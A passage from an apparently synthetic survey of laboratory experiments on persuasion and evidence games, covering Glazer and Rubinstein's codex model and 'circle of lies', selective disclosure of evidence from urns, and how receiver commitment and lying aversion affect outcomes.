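By checking less predictably, receivers wrongly accepted about 52 fewer bad hands with a high card but about 53 more bad hands without one. The equal error rates therefore support the prediction about payoffs more than the theory of how players reach them. The rule "accept if and only if the hand contains a 7 or higher" correctly predicted 83 per cent of decisions in Sender-Reveals and 75 per cent in Receiver-Verifies.

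Random checking resembles Glazer and Rubinstein's fair random mechanism, which is optimal in some problems but not in this one. If every sender exploited random checking fully, it would produce 22 errors across the 81 hands, or 27 per cent. Against the senders in the experiment, it would have been wrong only 21 per cent of the time, partly because some of them admitted having bad hands.

In the three treatments with a threshold of 11, senders truthfully reported only 12 to 20 per cent of bad hands. In the baseline, that was enough to make their messages informative, contrary to the prediction. Receivers did not use this information, and their error rate of 48 per cent was higher than it would have been if they had rejected everyone.

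Two rules that are optimal in theory for a receiver who can commit would also have done well against these imperfect senders. In Sender-Reveals, the receiver accepts if the sender claims a good hand and shows a 7 or higher. In Receiver-Verifies, she checks the card that the sender claims is higher, and accepts if he claimed a good hand and the card matches his claim and is at least 7. Each rule would have earned her more than 99 per cent of what she could have earned by responding optimally to the senders' actual behaviour. Other rules are equally good in theory but would have earned less against these senders. For example, a receiver who ignores what the sender says about his hand cannot benefit when he admits that it is bad.

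### When the sender has trouble finding a lie that works

Senders with bad hands usually kept part of their report true. In Sender-Reveals, 79 per cent of those with a 7 or higher reported that card correctly and exaggerated the other by at least enough to claim a good hand. Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, study a sender who can lie only by adjusting the truth in this way. Their model has no hard evidence, so the sender may say anything and the receiver cannot check it, but the sender has a limited ability to work out which lies the receiver will accept.

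The opening example is a customer at a bar in Tel Aviv. The hostess explained that once the bar was full, only people meeting a friend inside could enter. The customer then said that a friend was inside, a lie the customer would not have thought of without her explanation.

In the model, the sender's type is a list of true answers to several yes-or-no questions, and the receiver wants to accept only certain lists. She commits to a *codex*, a set of rules such as "if your first answer is yes, your second must be no." The rules cannot make conflicting demands on the same person. The sender first checks whether his true answers satisfy the codex. If they don't, he looks for rules he breaks and changes the answers they dictate, but keeps the answers that made those rules apply to him. If the new list breaks another rule, he always goes back to his true answers before trying a different change.

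Suppose an employer wants people who have the same attitude, positive or negative, to three scenarios. If she requires the second and third answers to match the first, anyone can pass by repeating his first answer. She can do better by arranging the scenarios in a circle and requiring that whenever two successive answers differ, the next one match the second.

Someone whose true answers are positive, negative, negative fails. His third answer differs from his first, which comes next in the circle, so his second must match his first. He changes his second answer to positive, but it then differs from his third, so his first should be negative. Each of the six inconsistent lists leads to another inconsistent list, a pattern Glazer and Rubinstein call a "circle of lies". People with consistent attitudes pass by telling the truth.

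Two undeserving lists are connected if they differ in one answer. With this method, the receiver can provably accept exactly the people she wants, without any of them having to lie, if and only if every connected group of undeserving lists contains a closed loop.

A group without a loop can still be manageable if one of its lists has a deserving neighbor that has another deserving neighbor. The receiver then rejects the first deserving list and accepts the second. Undeserving senders are led to the first list and fail, but a deserving sender for whom the first list is true is led to the second, so he has to lie to pass.

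Neither method works if she wants people who approve of exactly one of three solutions. The list of someone who approves of none has only deserving neighbors, so it is not part of a loop of undeserving lists, and the first method fails. None of those neighbors has a deserving neighbor, so the second method fails too.

Glazer and Rubinstein tested the model online with people from more than 30 countries who had taken a course in game theory. Participants said whether they usually went to bed before midnight, whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake, and whether they were born on an odd or even day. They then saw six rules and had to imagine answering the same questions to enter a lottery whose organizers could not check their answers. Only two of the eight possible combinations of answers satisfied the rules.

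One rule was that people who go to bed before midnight and were born on an even day must prefer cheesecake. Someone who met both conditions but preferred chocolate cake could pass by saying he preferred cheesecake. Someone who went to bed before midnight and preferred chocolate cake but was born on an odd day broke a different rule, which led him to claim he was born on an even day. That claim made him break the cheesecake rule, so the model predicts that he would fail.

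The experiment used three sets of rules. The table groups people by what the model predicts for someone with their true answers, and shows how many in each group gave answers that passed. The third set had no one in the middle group because it used a circle of lies.

| Rules | Could pass by telling the truth | Could pass by a lie the rules suggest | Should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 80% of 104 | 54% of 180 | 36% of 261 |
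| Second set | 88% of 52 | 63% of 123 | 45% of 65 |
| Third set | 81% of 26 | – | 34% of 100 |

The order of the success rates fits the model, but the rates themselves do not. The model predicts that everyone in the first two groups will pass and everyone in the third will fail. People in the third group did better than the 25 per cent success rate expected from random answers. They also took longer than the other groups, with a median time on the first set, among those who passed, of 317 seconds, compared with 125 in the first group and 157 in the second.

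The lies people chose provide stronger evidence for the model. In the middle group with the first set of rules, 97 people gave answers that passed, and 68 per cent of them chose the one of the two passing lists that the rules suggested. Among the 72 people who passed and for whom both lists were only one change away from the truth, 75 per cent chose the suggested list, so the pattern does not seem to come simply from people trying one change at a time.

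### Are receivers skeptical enough?

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jin, Luca and Martin found in a 2021 laboratory experiment that receivers are not skeptical enough of silence, which leads senders to conceal unfavorable evidence. It also lists 11 other studies in which senders concealed more than theory predicts, including one by Hagenbach and Saucet (2024). According to Burdea and colleagues, disclosure moves closer to full unraveling when people play repeatedly and learn the results.

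Senders can also be vague instead of silent. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018), in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, varied which types of sender would gain from being mistaken for which other types. Types whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed everything, while the others sent vague messages. Receivers took the evidence into account, and they did better when these incentives did not form a cycle, as they do when type A wants to pass for type B and type B for type A. Such cycles cannot occur when preferences are state-independent, because all types then agree on which type it is best to be taken for. Players' behaviour largely fitted a model in which they repeatedly rule out obviously bad strategies, without necessarily reaching an equilibrium.

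Farina and colleagues studied a sender who has more evidence than he can show. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. The sender knew its color and saw N balls drawn from it with replacement, each labeled A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45 per cent of balls were A's and 10 per cent were D's. In the yellow urn, these proportions were reversed. The sender could show the receiver up to K balls, and she then stated how likely the urn was to be red. He earned more the higher her answer was, and she earned more on average the more accurate it was. The 414 participants, all students at Columbia or New York University, played 30 rounds each, and the analysis uses the last 15.

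The sender could show K of his N balls, where K was 1 or 3 and N was K, 10 or 50. Receivers always knew both numbers. Suppose the sender can show one ball, always shows his best, and shows an A. If he had only one ball, the receiver should be 82 per cent sure that the urn is red. If he had ten, she should be only about 60 per cent sure, because he would find at least one A in the yellow urn 65 per cent of the time. If he had 50, she would learn almost nothing from the A.

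When senders could show every ball they had, they showed 66 per cent of the balls if they had one and 63 per cent if they had three. Theory predicts at least 78 and 73 per cent respectively, because in equilibrium senders can hide only D's. When senders had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they used at least 95 per cent of their opportunities to show one. They had much less reason to hide balls in this case, because they could pick good ones.

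To measure how selective they were, Farina and colleagues scored each A as 4, B as 3, C as 2, and D or a missing ball as 1. The average scores, with predictions in brackets, were:

| Balls the sender can show | All available balls | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 (2.57) | 3.63 (3.83) | 3.61 (4.00) |
| 3 | 2.27 (2.52) | 3.24 (3.52) | 3.54 (3.98) |

Most senders played close to the equilibrium, but a minority, whom Farina and colleagues call *deception averse*, showed their best balls only when the urn was red. When it was yellow, they held back A's that would have misled the receiver. Because of these senders, messages were more informative than theory predicts, especially when senders had many balls.

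Receivers were more skeptical of the same message when N was higher and when the sender could have shown more balls, but their estimates were still too high in every treatment. Their mistakes were about equally large whether the sender had hidden evidence or selected it, but selection caused more error overall because it was much more common. A law that required senders to show exactly K balls would therefore do little to reduce these errors when senders have many more to choose from.

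The response to N is close to Rappoport's prediction that a receiver who expects the sender to have more evidence responds less favourably. But his theorem assumes that the sender can show all his evidence, and a sender with 50 balls could show only three. The experiment therefore supports the reasoning behind the theorem in a setting the theorem does not cover.

### Does commitment make a difference?

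In an experiment presented by Fréchette (2017), commitment by the sender made communication less informative when the sender's information was verifiable and more informative when it was not. Theory predicts both effects, because a sender with proof can gain by committing to reveal less, as the prosecutor did, while a sender without proof can use commitment to make claims credible. The effects differed in size from the predictions, with communication more informative than predicted in the verifiable treatments and less informative than predicted in the others.

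Hart and colleagues proved that, in a certain class of evidence games, the receiver gains nothing by committing to her rewards in advance. Osun and Ozbay (2025), in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, tested this in the laboratory with a simple game from that class. The outcomes with and without commitment differed, and commitment had value. A summary by Bates White, an economic consulting firm, reports that commitment raised senders' overall rewards and made receivers' evaluations more accurate.

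Osun and Ozbay show that an aversion to lying can explain their results. Some senders may show unfavorable evidence even though it lowers their reward, and a receiver who can commit can take advantage of this.

The dean's first example shows how this could work. Professors with no letter are worth 60, and those with a rejection are worth 30. Suppose that hiding a letter bothers a professor as much as losing 10 in salary. Without commitment, hiding a rejection still raises his salary from 30 to 50. That gain of 20 outweighs his discomfort, so he hides the rejection and the dean's expected loss remains 150.

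If she can commit, she can offer a salary of about 43.3 to a professor who shows a rejection and 53.3 to one who shows nothing. The difference is now only 10, so professors with rejections are willing to show them, and her expected loss falls to about 67. Without commitment, she would cut the salary to 30 as soon as she saw a rejection, and professors who expected this would hide theirs. The equivalence theorem does not apply because a professor cares about what he shows as well as what he earns.
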